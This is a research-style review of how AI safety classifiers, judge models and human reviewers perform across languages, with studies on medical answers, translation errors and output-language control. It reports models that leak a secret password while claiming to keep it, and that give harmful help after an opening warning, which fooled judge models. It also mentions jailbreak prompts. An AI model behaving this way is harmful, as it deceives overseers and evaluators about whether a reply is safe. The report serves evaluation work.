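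The study also reports false alarms and misses at each system's usual threshold. These are the figures for the two larger guard models in five of the languages.

| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: false alarms | Qwen3Guard 8B: misses | PolyGuard: false alarms | PolyGuard: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 65.4% | 5.5% |
| Mandarin | 23.0% | 24.3% | 61.2% | 5.7% |
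| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Both models missed far more hate in Hindi than in English. Reporting only false alarms would have hidden this and made it seem that Hindi speakers get the fairest treatment. The word list is the most extreme case, because its Hindi entries are in Devanagari script, so it had no false alarms in Hindi but missed every hateful text.

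PolyGuard had its highest false-alarm rate and second-highest miss rate in Arabic. Sabadin and colleagues conclude that the community a system wrongly flags most can also be the one it protects least. The evidence for the false-alarm part of this conclusion is weak, because in their own statistical test, PolyGuard's false-alarm rates varied between languages no more than chance would produce. Its miss rates did vary more than chance would produce.

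Chance alone can produce a large gap between a classifier's best and worst languages. If a classifier had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages and researchers tested 100 texts per language, the gap between the lowest and highest measured error rates would average 9.2 percentage points.

A fixed threshold can treat languages unequally in an output classifier, as it can in a monitor that reads activations. The toxicity classifier flags texts that score above 0.5, but its typical score for a harmless text was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. A separate threshold for each language would correct some of this imbalance, but it wouldn't help much in Arabic, where the classifier barely separates toxic texts from harmless ones. Lowering the threshold for Arabic would add about as many false alarms as it removed misses.

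The study has several limitations. The researchers gave the guard models hate speech as if it were a user's request, which isn't the task the models were built for. The study covers eleven languages, none with very little training data, and the Hindi result may reflect the Latin script more than the language. All three authors hold positions at Tuteliq, a company that sells harm-detection systems of the kind the paper argues for. But they didn't test Tuteliq's product, and they published each system's output so others can check their figures.

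### Test sets translated from English

Kumar and colleagues translated their test set from English and kept the English labels. Upadhayay and Behzadan did the same, and Bansal and Mishra used machine translations of six benchmarks for their main tests in other languages. Translation takes little effort and lets researchers compare the same text in every language. When the texts are written separately in each language, as in the study by Sabadin and colleagues, some of the difference in results between languages may come from the texts rather than the language.

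A label can become wrong when its text is translated, because translation may soften a threat or make an innocent phrase offensive. Kumar and colleagues had people judge 50 examples per language in both English and translation, and the majority labels for the two versions nearly always matched. Individual judges agreed with one another much less often, so many of the examples were hard to classify in any language.

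Text translated from English also differs from what people write in their own language, because it contains few local insults, little slang, and few references to local politics. *AFRIGUARD* partly addresses this with local scenarios and translations corrected by native speakers, but its prompts were still first written in English. A classifier could do well on all these tests and still miss a threat that any speaker of the language would recognize.

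The test can also be too similar to the training data. When Kumar and colleagues trained PolyGuard only on translated examples, it scored 85.0 on their translated test set, while a version trained only on real conversations scored 64.7. On a group of other multilingual benchmarks, both versions scored about 74.6. The large gap on the translated test therefore probably reflects the similarity between training and test data more than how well each version would work for users. The real conversations also covered different kinds of harm, so translation can't be the only reason for the gap.

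### A worked example

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose a model writes 1,000 harmful replies, some in English and the rest in another language. Its classifier misses 10% of them in English and 35% in the other language. If e is the share in English, the number of misses is

1,000 × (0.10 × e + 0.35 × (1 − e)) = 350 − 250 × e

| Replies in English | Missed in English | Missed in the other language | Total missed |
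|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 350 | 350 |
| 20% | 20 | 280 | 300 |
| 50% | 50 | 175 | 225 |
| 80% | 80 | 70 | 150 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Suppose an update corrects the model's habit of answering in English, and the share of these replies in English falls from 80% to 20%. With the same classifier, misses double from 150 to 300, and flagged replies fall from 850 to 700. A developer who tracks only flags could mistake this for an improvement in safety. To notice the problem, the developer would need to measure the miss rate separately for each language.

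The formula doesn't apply when each reply is half in English and half in the other language. Suppose the classifier checks the halves separately and flags the reply if either one looks harmful. If only the English half is harmful, it misses 100 of the 1,000 replies. If only the other half is harmful, it misses 350. If both are harmful and the errors are independent, it misses 35, because it has to miss both halves.

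The example also assumes that the model writes the same number of harmful replies in each language. Models refuse harmful requests at different rates in different languages, so a change of output language could change that number too.

### Why an English default helps the classifier but not the user

In the example, moving every reply from the other language into English lowers the miss rate from 35% to 10%, which prevents 250 misses. Suppose the 1,000 harmful replies are among a million replies to people who wrote in the other language, and 30% of those people can't read English. The change would also make about 300,000 harmless replies unreadable to the people who asked for them, and a developer who looked only at the miss rate wouldn't see that.

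Answering in English may help less than this if the classifier also needs the prompt to judge the answer. The user's question would still be in the other language, and the classifier might not process it accurately enough to classify an English reply like "yes".

With a system like X-Guard, the user can receive a reply in Hindi while the classifier checks an English translation. This helps only if the classifier makes fewer errors on the translation than another classifier would make on the original. X-Guard was more accurate than Llama Guard 3 in Hindi but less accurate in French, so a developer would have to test both approaches in each language.

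## Can human reviewers judge replies in languages they do not read?

When a classifier flags a reply, a person may have to decide whether the flag was correct. Much of the evidence on review across languages comes from social media companies, because they have long made such decisions about posts and EU law requires the largest of them to publish details. With chatbots, a reviewer may also need to read the question, as a classifier does, and the question can be in a different language from the reply.

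### From flag to appeal

X's *DSA Transparency Report* describes how the social network reviews reported posts. A moderator checks the post against X's rules and then against local law. If the case is unclear, the moderator can ask for a second or third opinion or pass it to specialists, some of whom know the language. The company's lawyers are the final step. Someone who knows the language may therefore see a post only late in the review, or not at all if a bad translation makes a threat look harmless and gives the moderator no reason to pass it on.

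Suppose a chatbot developer uses a similar process, and a parent's Arabic question about fever medicine gets a reply in English. If the system chooses a reviewer by the language of the reply, the reviewer can read the dose but perhaps not the question, and so may not realize that the patient is a small child. If it chooses by the language of the question, the reviewer reads Arabic and may well read English too. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci note in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) that Meta reports all its moderators are proficient in English.

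Choosing a reviewer by the question's language works less well when neither the question nor the reply is in English. The EU's 24 official languages form 276 pairs. Reviewers who each read English and one other language could handle the 23 pairs that include English. The other 253 would need a translation or someone who reads both languages. If a reply changes from English to Thai partway, the language detector may label all of it as English, so it may go to a reviewer who can read only the opening.

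Even a correct language label can be too broad for choosing a suitable reviewer. In *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, Lien and Vishwanath cite a Facebook manager who said that most reviewers of Mandarin posts worked in Singapore. Many of the posts came from Taiwan and Hong Kong, where usage and politics differ from Singapore's.

A reviewer will probably pass a correct, harmless answer in the wrong language because it breaks no safety rule. The company will then have no record of the language error unless the review form has a box for it.

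A user can appeal if the company blocks a reply or suspends an account. On social media, appeals that are heard often succeed. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that independent dispute bodies in the EU reviewed more than 1,800 cases involving major platforms and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. People presumably appeal when they have a good case, so the error rate for all decisions is probably much lower. Few appeals reach independent review. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals from Facebook and Instagram users, received nearly 400,000 in 2023 and decided 53 cases. An appeal is also of little use if the second reviewer relies on the same faulty translation as the first.

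### How many moderators read each language?

Article 42 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to report on their moderation staff at least every six months. The reports must show these staff "broken down by each applicable official language of the Member States", as quoted in DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023).

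The counts below come from X's report and predate July 2025, when the EU introduced a standard format. The same person can appear in both columns.

| Language | Moderators with this as primary language | Moderators with this as secondary language |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1,117 | not listed |
| German | 69 | 71 |
| French | 67 | 74 |
| Spanish | 15 | 41 |
| Portuguese | 5 | 22 |
| Italian | 1 | 2 |
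| Bulgarian | 1 | 1 |
| Croatian, Greek, Irish, Latvian, Polish | 0 | 1 each |

X lists nobody for the other 12 official languages, including Dutch, Romanian and Swedish. These 1,275 people also handle reports from outside the EU.

*Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compared the number of moderators for each language with the number of posts in it. For languages spoken mainly in the Global South, which in this study include Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, X had on average 7.5% as many moderators per post as it had for English, and YouTube had 55%. The Media Leader reports from the same study that X had about as many moderators for Italian as for Bulgarian, although Italian had 78 times as many posts.

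The newest figures show fewer moderators overall. TikTok reported 3,738 in the EU in August 2026, down 41% from 6,354 in October 2024, although the number rose by 64 in the first half of 2026 (Social Media Today). Meta's total fell from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900 in August (Drecksler, 2026). These totals don't show which languages lost staff. In 2024, TikTok had no moderators dedicated to Maltese or Irish, but it said it covered at least one official language of every member state (Kroet, 2024). Both statements can be true because English is also an official language in Malta and Ireland.

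The breakdowns by language are also less reliable than they look. Trujillo and colleagues checked the first reports in the standard format, which cover the second half of 2025. YouTube listed 6,024 "language-agnostic" moderators without explaining the term, and X reported slightly more moderators proficient in English than moderators in total. Snapchat said it doesn't generally track the language of content. *Trading nuance for scale* points out that the DSA doesn't require platforms to report the language of the posts they act on either, so the number of Polish moderators can't be compared with the number of Polish cases.

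None of these figures describes the people who review chatbot conversations. Maynard lists 33 services with DSA reports for the second half of 2025, among them social networks, shops, search engines and Wikipedia, but no standalone AI chatbot. Article 42 applies only to services the EU has designated as very large, so it doesn't require other AI developers to count their reviewers by language. Some developers publish other information by language, such as Anthropic's test scores for Claude, but a high score in Yoruba doesn't mean anyone on staff can read a Yoruba reply.

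### Can another model do the judging?

A company that has no reviewer for a language can use a language model to judge the reply instead. Government AI safety bodies from several countries tested this in a 2025 exercise led by Singapore. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

The testers gave prompts in ten languages to two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The prompts concerned privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and other crime, or were jailbreaks, which try to get a model to break its rules. A third model judged whether each reply was acceptable and whether it was a refusal, and people who knew the language judged the same replies. The model's judgments differed from the people's in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7%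 in Korean. The rate was at most 5% in the other four languages, including English.

Most often, the reply opened with a warning but then gave harmful help, and the judge accepted it because of the warning. In one of the cruder errors, from a French test, a model that was supposed to keep the password "Delta012" secret replied that it couldn't reveal the password but that it wasn't "Delta012", and the judge concluded that the secret was safe.

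Other errors depended on the language. The judge detected refusals in Farsi only when they came at the start of the reply, but Farsi refusals often begin with an explanation, perhaps because a direct refusal would be impolite. It also missed details that the Farsi annotator caught. When asked for secret defense information, a model refused in both English and Farsi, but the Farsi reply ended by recommending apps such as Telegram for passing on such information.

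These rates don't reliably rank the languages. Jailbreaks caused the most disagreement in every non-English language where the testers used them, but the testers left them out of the Farsi and Cantonese tests, so judging was easier there. Some disagreements were also only about whether a reply was a refusal. In French, the judge and the human annotators agreed 97% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable.

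The human verdicts have weaknesses too. Most languages had few annotators, Farsi had only one, and annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw a prompt again. The Cantonese annotator questioned the rules, which let instructions for making a fake video of a public figure pass because they included a warning.

A later exercise tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, in nine languages. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* reports that two judge models disagreed with human annotators in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were too lenient in most languages. Judging a series of actions is harder than judging one reply, so the higher rates don't show that judges got worse. The AI developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, cites the Japanese and Telugu results from the earlier exercise in its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual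 Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026).

Newer judge models may well do better. But to find out whether its judge works in Telugu, a company has to compare the judge's ratings with those of reviewers who read Telugu, so it still needs some of them.

### What a translation leaves out

The other option is to translate the reply for a reviewer who doesn't read the language. According to a leaked company document that Lien and Vishwanath cite, Facebook was short of moderators for some languages and ran borderline posts through Google Translate so that English speakers could judge them.

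Lien and Vishwanath took four Mandarin phrases from the document, along with the English translations that Facebook's reviewers would have seen. They showed the originals to people in Taiwan and the translations to people in the United States, and asked whether each phrase broke a platform's rules on hate, violence and sexual content. The analysis covers 88 Mandarin readers and 175 English readers.

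| Translation shown to English readers | Actual meaning | Who objected more often |
|---|---|---|
| "Monkey" | "You go die" | Mandarin readers |
| "thief" | "Devious woman" | Mandarin readers |
| "When you don't have clothes, you're basically a thug" | An insult to zhentou, performers in temple processions | Mandarin readers, but the difference could be chance |
| "Die loyal fans" | "Dead Chung's fans" | English readers |

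The first phrase is slang that wishes for someone's death. It is apparently spelled by sound, and its first character means "monkey". The translation mentions the monkey but omits the death wish, which no reviewer could have recovered from the English. The last phrase has the opposite problem, because its clumsy translation sounds more threatening than the original.

Four phrases are far too few to estimate an error rate, and Facebook chose them as borderline cases. The two groups also lived in different countries, so they may have had different ideas about what a platform should allow. The researchers had to exclude more than a third of the original English respondents because they objected to at least two plainly harmless phrases, such as a birthday greeting. Today's language models would probably translate the slang better, especially if they were given the surrounding conversation. The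 study is still useful because it tested what readers concluded from a translation, which translation quality scores don't measure.

Translation is also likely to lose tone. When the testers in the joint exercise asked about denying girls an education, the English reply condemned the idea, while the Farsi reply said that girls could benefit from education and disagreed only gently. A reviewer reading a translation can't easily tell whether such mildness is ordinary politeness in Farsi, a weak answer or a product of the translation. Implied threats are also hard to judge in translation, because the words themselves may be harmless and only a local reader would know what they refer to.

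Translation also removes the evidence that a reply was in the wrong language. In the Cantonese tests, one model answered 50% of the prompts entirely in English and 42% entirely in Mandarin. The other wrote 43% of its replies in Mandarin and 42% in a mixture of Mandarin and Cantonese. A Cantonese speaker can easily tell written Mandarin from written Cantonese, but the two would look the same in an English translation. If an Arabic reply contains an English word, such as the unit of a dose, a reviewer who reads only the translation can't tell that the word was originally in English.

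A company could easily avoid this loss by showing reviewers the original next to the translation and marking the language of each passage. Reviewers would then know that the reply had switched languages, even if they couldn't read either one. Vij and colleagues suggest adding a separate label for mixed-language replies, so that annotators don't have to choose between "acceptable" and "unacceptable".

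### Myanmar and northern Ethiopia

Sabadin and colleagues point to two cases in which weak language coverage on social media had grave consequences. In 2018, the nonprofit BSR, which Facebook had commissioned to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar, concluded that the company had not done enough to stop people from using the platform to stir up division and incite violence. In 2023, Amnesty International reported that during the conflict in northern Ethiopia, Meta's moderation systems had failed to detect and respond properly to posts against the Tigrayan community, while its algorithms spread those posts further. Sabadin and colleagues write that in both cases, the people most exposed spoke the languages the systems served least.

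Language was only part of the problem, because Facebook's ranking algorithms also helped spread the posts in Ethiopia, and better-staffed moderation would not have changed those algorithms. The two cases are strong evidence that a company can fail to control serious harm in languages it covers poorly, but they can't show how much of that harm more reviewers would have prevented.

They apply only partly to chatbots. A hateful post can reach thousands of people within hours, but a chatbot's reply normally goes to one person, and no algorithm spreads it unless that person publishes it. The developer also controls the model that writes the replies, so it can correct a fault for everyone at once, which Facebook could not do with its users.

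But because these conversations are private, hardly anyone outside the company can see a pattern of bad replies across thousands of them in Tigrinya, one of the languages of northern Ethiopia. When posts are public, local journalists and human rights groups can read them and raise the alarm if the company doesn't. If the classifier misses the bad replies and no reviewer reads the language, the developer may learn of them only from users who notice the problem and complain.

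## What risks do users run when they cannot read the reply?

Users can complain about a bad reply only if they notice that it is bad. They notice at once when an answer arrives in a language they can't read, but if they ask for a letter in such a language and send it to someone else, they may never find out what it said. The risk therefore depends on how much of the text the user can read and what they want it for.

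No published study appears to have followed people who received chatbot replies they couldn't read. The documented cases of harm involve medicine labels and asylum applications, and a few experiments have tested how people handle translations they can't check. Applying this evidence to chatbot users is an inference.

### A reply the user can't read at all

If the parent who asked in Arabic about fever medicine can't read the English answer, they won't learn the dose or see any warning to take the child to a doctor. Most people would probably ask again or paste the reply into a translation tool, so the danger is greatest when there is no time to do either.

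Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, asked six models 12 questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis in English and Hausa, a language with tens of millions of speakers in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. Llama 3.1 8B answered a substantial minority of the Hausa questions in Swahili, an unrelated language. MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, gave no answer to most of them. Two Hausa speakers graded the replies and disagreed about whether an unintelligible answer to an emergency was harmful. One said it was, because the person wouldn't learn that they needed urgent care. The other looked only for dangerous content. The researchers decided to count a failure to deliver urgent advice as harm. That seems right for judging the risk to users, although the emergencies were invented and no patient received the replies.

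A user who can't read the reply can't tell whether the assistant has answered, refused or asked for more information. Refusals are probably uncommon for health questions. *HealMed* (2026), a medical test in nine languages, counted explicit refusals among 400 open-ended answers per language. GPT-4o refused 1.5% of the time in Swahili, 2.0% in Zulu and never in English. The newer GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash never refused in any of these three languages.

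Much less is known about people in crisis. According to *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026), people can contact the Sahar helpline in Hebrew or Arabic, but researchers have published an analysis of only the Hebrew conversations. *EMPATH* (2026), a test for emotional-support chatbots, reports that crisis services and indirect ways of expressing distress differ considerably between Mexican Spanish and English. Some people probably miss a helpline number because they can't read the sentence around it, and others may get a readable reply with a number that doesn't work in their country, though both of these risks are inferences.

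The risk of relying on a translation tool depends on how well it handles the user's language. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) compared a Microsoft translation system with professional translators on 34 sets of instructions that a Seattle children's hospital had given to families. Other translators graded 148 short sections without knowing which version they were reading. The table shows the share of sections with errors that could delay care, impair it or harm the patient.

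| Language | Machine translation | Professional translation |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

One translation left out an instruction to take rescue medicine, and another told parents to check the position of a "test tube" instead of a feeding tube. Chatbots may translate better than this system did, at least into some languages. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* found no harmful errors in ChatGPT-4's translations into Albanian, Portuguese and Vietnamese. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT and Google Translate matched professionals in Spanish and Portuguese but made significantly more clinically important errors than professionals in Haitian Creole. Martos and colleagues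 note that US law requires a person to review machine translations of medical documents when accuracy is essential. Someone translating a chatbot's reply at home has no such reviewer.

Users may also fail to notice translation errors. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, showed 452 visitors to a museum in Washington several Spanish messages with English translations and asked which of two pictures each message described. Visitors who knew no Spanish didn't notice any of the errors, even awkward English that other English speakers had recognized as faulty. Misleading translations often led them to the wrong picture. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people relied on the translations mainly because they couldn't check them, rather than because they were confident in them. The task was to help find a lost item, so people may be more careful with medical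 advice.

### A reply the user can partly read

Knowing some of the language may protect users less than they expect. In the museum study, visitors who knew some Spanish noticed awkward wording but missed errors that changed the meaning, and they too chose the wrong picture more often when a translation was misleading. Only visitors who knew Spanish well performed about the same with good and bad translations.

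All these visitors could read the English, so the study is only indirect evidence about a user who understands only part of a reply. Such a user would probably recognize numbers and the names of medicines first. A parent with a little English might pick out "paracetamol" and "5 ml" but miss "not" or "unless", and give a dose the reply had warned against.

The way models phrase their replies could make this worse. Vij and colleagues found that models sometimes refused in Cantonese by describing legal alternatives without saying no. A reader who catches only some of the words could mistake this for help with the original request. Other replies in the same tests opened with a warning and then gave harmful help, so a reader could understand the instructions but miss the warning. The models also mixed other languages into their replies in every language tested except English and French. Nobody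 appears to have tested how people who understand only part of such replies interpret them.

### One foreign word in a good reply

The clearest documented harm comes from the English word "once", which is also Spanish for eleven. Gaunt (2007), a medication safety analyst, describes a Spanish-speaking mother who followed a label written half in English and half in Spanish and put a prescription cream on her baby's rash up to 11 times a day. ABC7 Chicago's *Computer-translated Rx labels often have errors* reports that a man misread the same word and took 11 pills of each of his two blood pressure medicines.

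AHRQ PSNet's *Accuracy of computer-generated, spanish-language medicine labels* summarizes a 2010 study that found at least one error in half of the labels produced by commercial translation systems. No language model was involved, but a chatbot that left the English word "once" in a Spanish reply could cause the same mistake, because "once" means "eleven" in Spanish.

A Chinese character in a Spanish sentence is obviously out of place, and the user can ask what it means. The English word "once" is more dangerous there because it is also Spanish for "eleven", so the user may misread it without noticing. The severity ratings that Oh and colleagues collected couldn't capture this danger, since a reader who doesn't notice a mistake isn't bothered by it. Automatic checks would probably miss the word too, because both languages use Latin letters.

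### Text for someone else

A user may ask for text in a language they don't know because someone else has to read it. Even if the model uses the right language, it can still cause harm, because the user can't check the text and the recipient may not know that a machine wrote it.

The most serious reports come from Respond Crisis Translation, a group of translators who work with refugees. Its *Lost in AI mistranslation* describes asylum seekers who depend on machine translation for their documents and lose their cases over "inconsistencies" that the translations created. *AI Machine Translation Jeopardizing Afghan Asylum Claims*, also from the group, attributes the rejection of at least one Afghan refugee's claim to such errors. These are an advocacy group's accounts of its own work. They show that the risk is real, but not how often a translation error decides a case.

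Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, tested whether people can catch bad translations before sending them. They asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish whether Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to send to a neighbor. Ten of the 20 translations were good enough to send. Participants judged each translation first unaided, then with one of four aids.

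| Aid | Correct decisions with the aid |
|---|---|
| Errors highlighted in the Spanish text | 64.7% |
| A language model's written assessment | 69.3% |
| Back-translation into English | 71.6% |
| Questions answered from both the original and the back-translation | 76.5% |

Guessing would produce the right decision 50% of the time. Every aid except the highlights led to significantly better decisions, but participants were still wrong almost a quarter of the time with the best one. With most of the aids, they were worse at recognizing bad translations than good ones. The written assessments made participants change a correct decision to a wrong one in 13.3% of cases, compared with 7.2% for back-translation, yet participants rated the two equally helpful.

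Back-translation can mislead users because the second translation may add an error, which makes good text look bad, or hide an error in the first. Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021), in *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, found that back-translation made people more confident in Czech and Estonian translations that were objectively no better.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 translations contain a serious error. Back-translation reveals 70 of these errors but also makes 90 of the 900 good translations look wrong. Of the 840 translations that still look fine, 30 contain a serious error. A user who relies only on those translations has reduced the risk of a serious error from 10% to 3.6%, which may be acceptable for a birthday message but not for a dose of medicine.

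### Are health answers worse in the user's language?

Users can read an answer in their own language, but it may be worse than one in English. The 2023 study "Better to Ask in English" drew attention to this problem. The researchers advised people who don't speak English not to rely on chatbots like ChatGPT for health advice, according to Georgia Tech's *Chatbots Are Poor Multilingual Healthcare Consultants, Study Finds*. They attributed the gap to training data, which is mostly English. Scientific American quoted one of them as saying that most medical education is also in English, even in countries where most people speak another language.

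By 2026, the size of the gap depended heavily on the model. *HealMed* tested 14 models on medical questions with fixed answers and compared their accuracy in six well-resourced languages with their accuracy in Thai, Swahili and Zulu. The five proprietary models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, were only 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points less accurate in the latter three languages, where each averaged at least 79%. None of the open or specialized medical models averaged more than 60% in those three. Overall accuracy did not reliably predict the gap. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5 72B both scored about 65% overall, but Gemma's gap was 9.7 points and Qwen's was 26.8.

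*HealMed* also had ten models write their own answers, which another model graded. GPT-5.4 did about as well in the three less-resourced languages as in the others. Across all ten models, most of them open, 17.0% of the Swahili answers and 30.9% of the Zulu answers were in the wrong language or a mix of languages. People who use weaker models in these languages may therefore get worse answers and have trouble reading them.

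Some earlier tests may have overstated the quality of these written answers. *HealMed* compared machine-translated questions with versions corrected by medical experts, and models scored lower on the corrected versions in 18 of 24 comparisons. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) found that models performed differently than they did in English in most of the 12 languages it tested, including languages with plenty of available text.

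The Hausa study shows how severe the gap can be for people who depend on small models that run without an internet connection. Gabriel and colleagues scored each answer from 2 (correct) to −1 (actively harmful). Five such models averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa, while a larger model accessed through Google's Gemini service went from 2.00 to 1.75. The drop for the small models is large enough to be convincing, but the comparison with the larger model is weak because its averages probably come from about eight replies. Five small models answering 24 questions each would account for 120 of the study's 128 replies.

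Training can also create a gap between languages. *HerHealthEval* (2026) tested whether models recognize when a woman's health question means she should see a doctor. One model wrongly classed such cases as routine 63% of the time in French and 64% in Arabic. After fine-tuning on several languages, it made this error more than 99% of the time in both, while its English result barely changed. Its French and Arabic results then agreed 99.1% of the time, so a developer who checked only whether those two matched would have found no problem. A corrected version did better in all three languages but still missed more than half of the cases.

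A fluent answer can also leave out an important warning. *Lost in AI mistranslation* reports 655 evaluations by linguists of how GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small answered refugees' questions. In one scenario, an undocumented person who couldn't see a doctor described chest pain, night sweats and weight loss. In every non-English evaluation, the reply listed herbal remedies. In English, Gemini sometimes withheld the list and urged the person to get medical care, but it never did so in Arabic, Pashto or Kurdish. Even a user who understood the Arabic reply could therefore fail to learn that the symptoms might be serious.

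Asking in English doesn't fully solve the problem for people who know only some. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) rewrote real requests for writing help at different levels of English fluency and gave them to 34 open models. The models didn't copy spelling mistakes, but they mirrored weaknesses in vocabulary and organization, and the least fluent prompts got substantially worse replies than the most fluent ones. The study didn't cover health questions, but a sick person who struggles to describe symptoms in English might also leave out something important.

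The system could also translate internally. *Language-dependent diagnostic safety of medical AI systems* found that passing text through translation consistently restored performance. Doctors in its clinical trial still had to edit 98.7% of the records, and records that went through Thai needed more correction than those that went through English. The model's confidence was not a reliable sign of failure, so a patient could not have used it to know when to be careful.

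### Are models less safe outside English?

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study of safety across languages, found no single pattern. The study collected 1.9 million replies to harmful requests in ten languages. It tested 61 configurations, each a model with particular sampling settings, from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, and each configuration answered every prompt ten times.

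A simple failure rate can't show whether an unsafe reply is due to the model, the prompt or the language. The researchers therefore fitted a formula from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions:

P(safe) = σ(α(i) × [θ(j) + δ(j,L) − β(i) − γ(L) − τ(i,L)])

Here σ turns the result into a probability. θ is the general safety of model j, and δ adjusts it for language L. β is the difficulty of prompt i in English, γ is the difficulty the language adds to every prompt, and τ is the difficulty it adds to this prompt in particular. α measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. For example, if α is 1 and the expression in square brackets equals 3, the model replies unsafely 4.7% of the time. If τ then rises by 1, the unsafe rate rises to 11.9%.

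Of the 61 configurations, 22 failed most often in English: all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Grok gave unsafe replies 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Misunderstood requests alone don't explain the lower rate in Bengali, since only 2.2% of the replies checked showed signs of misunderstanding. With a second set of prompts, 22 of 53 configurations failed most often in English.

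Zhang and colleagues considered three explanations for failures outside English:

- **Weaker ability.** GPT and Claude models were generally less safe outside English, which fits this explanation, but Grok and DeepSeek showed the reverse. The formula also infers ability from how safely a model behaves, so it can locate a weakness without explaining it.
- **Mistranslation.** Translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in τ. It mattered more in extreme cases, where the researchers found six severe mistranslations.
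- **Concepts that don't carry over.** Native speakers examined 30 perfectly translated prompts with unusually high τ and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. The researchers call this plausible but unproven because the sample is so small.

Replies also varied more from one attempt to the next in languages with little available text, so a developer who tests each prompt once could easily miss a failure.

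These results concern requests for harmful help, and the study counts a refusal as safe. They don't show that a Bengali speaker with an ordinary medical question is better off than an English speaker. As Gabriel and colleagues point out, a person asking how to treat a feverish child needs a correct answer, and a test of refusals doesn't measure whether they got one.

### What should an assistant do when it is unsure?

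An assistant can usually tell which language to use from the user's message, but not when the message is a photo of a medicine box, an English letter pasted without comment or a single word such as "ibuprofen". In those cases, it could ask which language the user wants, answer in two languages or follow the language setting of the app or phone. No published study appears to have compared these options, so the case for each rests on reasoning.

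Asking is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × L > c

where p is the probability that the user can read the language the assistant would choose, L is the cost of an unreadable reply and c is the cost of the question. Suppose an unreadable reply wastes two minutes and a question takes 20 seconds. If the assistant is 90% sure, the expected loss from answering is 12 seconds, so it should just answer. If it is 70% sure, the expected loss is 36 seconds, and it should ask. The user also has to be able to read the question, so the assistant should offer a choice of languages, each written in its own script.

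In an emergency, both a delay and an unreadable reply could be dangerous, which favors answering in two languages at once. However, this makes the reply longer, and the two versions may disagree, for example about the dose of a drug. A user who can read only one version can't notice the difference. A classifier that works better in English might also catch a problem in the English version and miss one in the other.

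Checking the language setting takes none of the user's time, but the setting can be wrong. People share phones, and some use an English interface because the app isn't available in their language. Bush and colleagues' warning about fixing one language for a whole session also applies to this setting, so the assistant should drop it as soon as the user writes in another language. If a user whose phone is set to Arabic sends only a photo of a medicine box, the assistant could answer in Arabic straight away and repeat the dose and the main warning in English.

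## How can developers control the output language, and what does it cost?

If a system has determined that its user reads Arabic, it still has to get the model to write in Arabic throughout. The easiest way is to ask for Arabic in the prompt. Developers can also change how the model chooses each token, or retrain the model. These two methods remove errors that a prompt can't, but they can also remove foreign words that belong in the answer. Nearly all the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier.

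### Prompts, examples and temperature

Naming the language works well when the whole reply would otherwise be in the wrong one. In the French tests in *Language-Aware Token Boosting*, naming the language cut the share of Llama 3 8B's summaries that were in the wrong language from 40.6% to 0.2%, using a few extra tokens. It worked less well in Korean.

Prompting is much less effective against stray characters. For *Language Confusion Gate*, the Qwen team tested a prompt that explained language confusion and showed a faulty Korean sentence with its correction. The share of Qwen3-8B's translations containing Chinese or Japanese characters fell only from 4.5% to 4.2%. The original prompts had already named the target language, so the longer explanation probably added little.

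Worked examples help most with base models. Marchisio and colleagues gave the base version of Command R five questions with answers, and its line-level pass rate on cross-language prompts rose from 1.1% to 95.0%. One example raised the finished Command R's pass rate from 68.1% to 82.9%. But an example in a foreign language seriously harmed results on same-language prompts, so a developer who uses this method should match the examples to the user's language. Every example also makes the prompt longer.

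Lowering the temperature needs no extra computation, but it makes replies less varied and helps little if the temperature is already low. Command R's word-level pass rate was 96.3% at a temperature of 0.3 and 97.2% at 0. In Qwen3-8B, always taking the most probable token cut the share of translations with Chinese or Japanese characters to 4.2%, the same small gain as the longer prompt. The gain was small because the wrong token is often the most probable one.

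### The Language Confusion Gate

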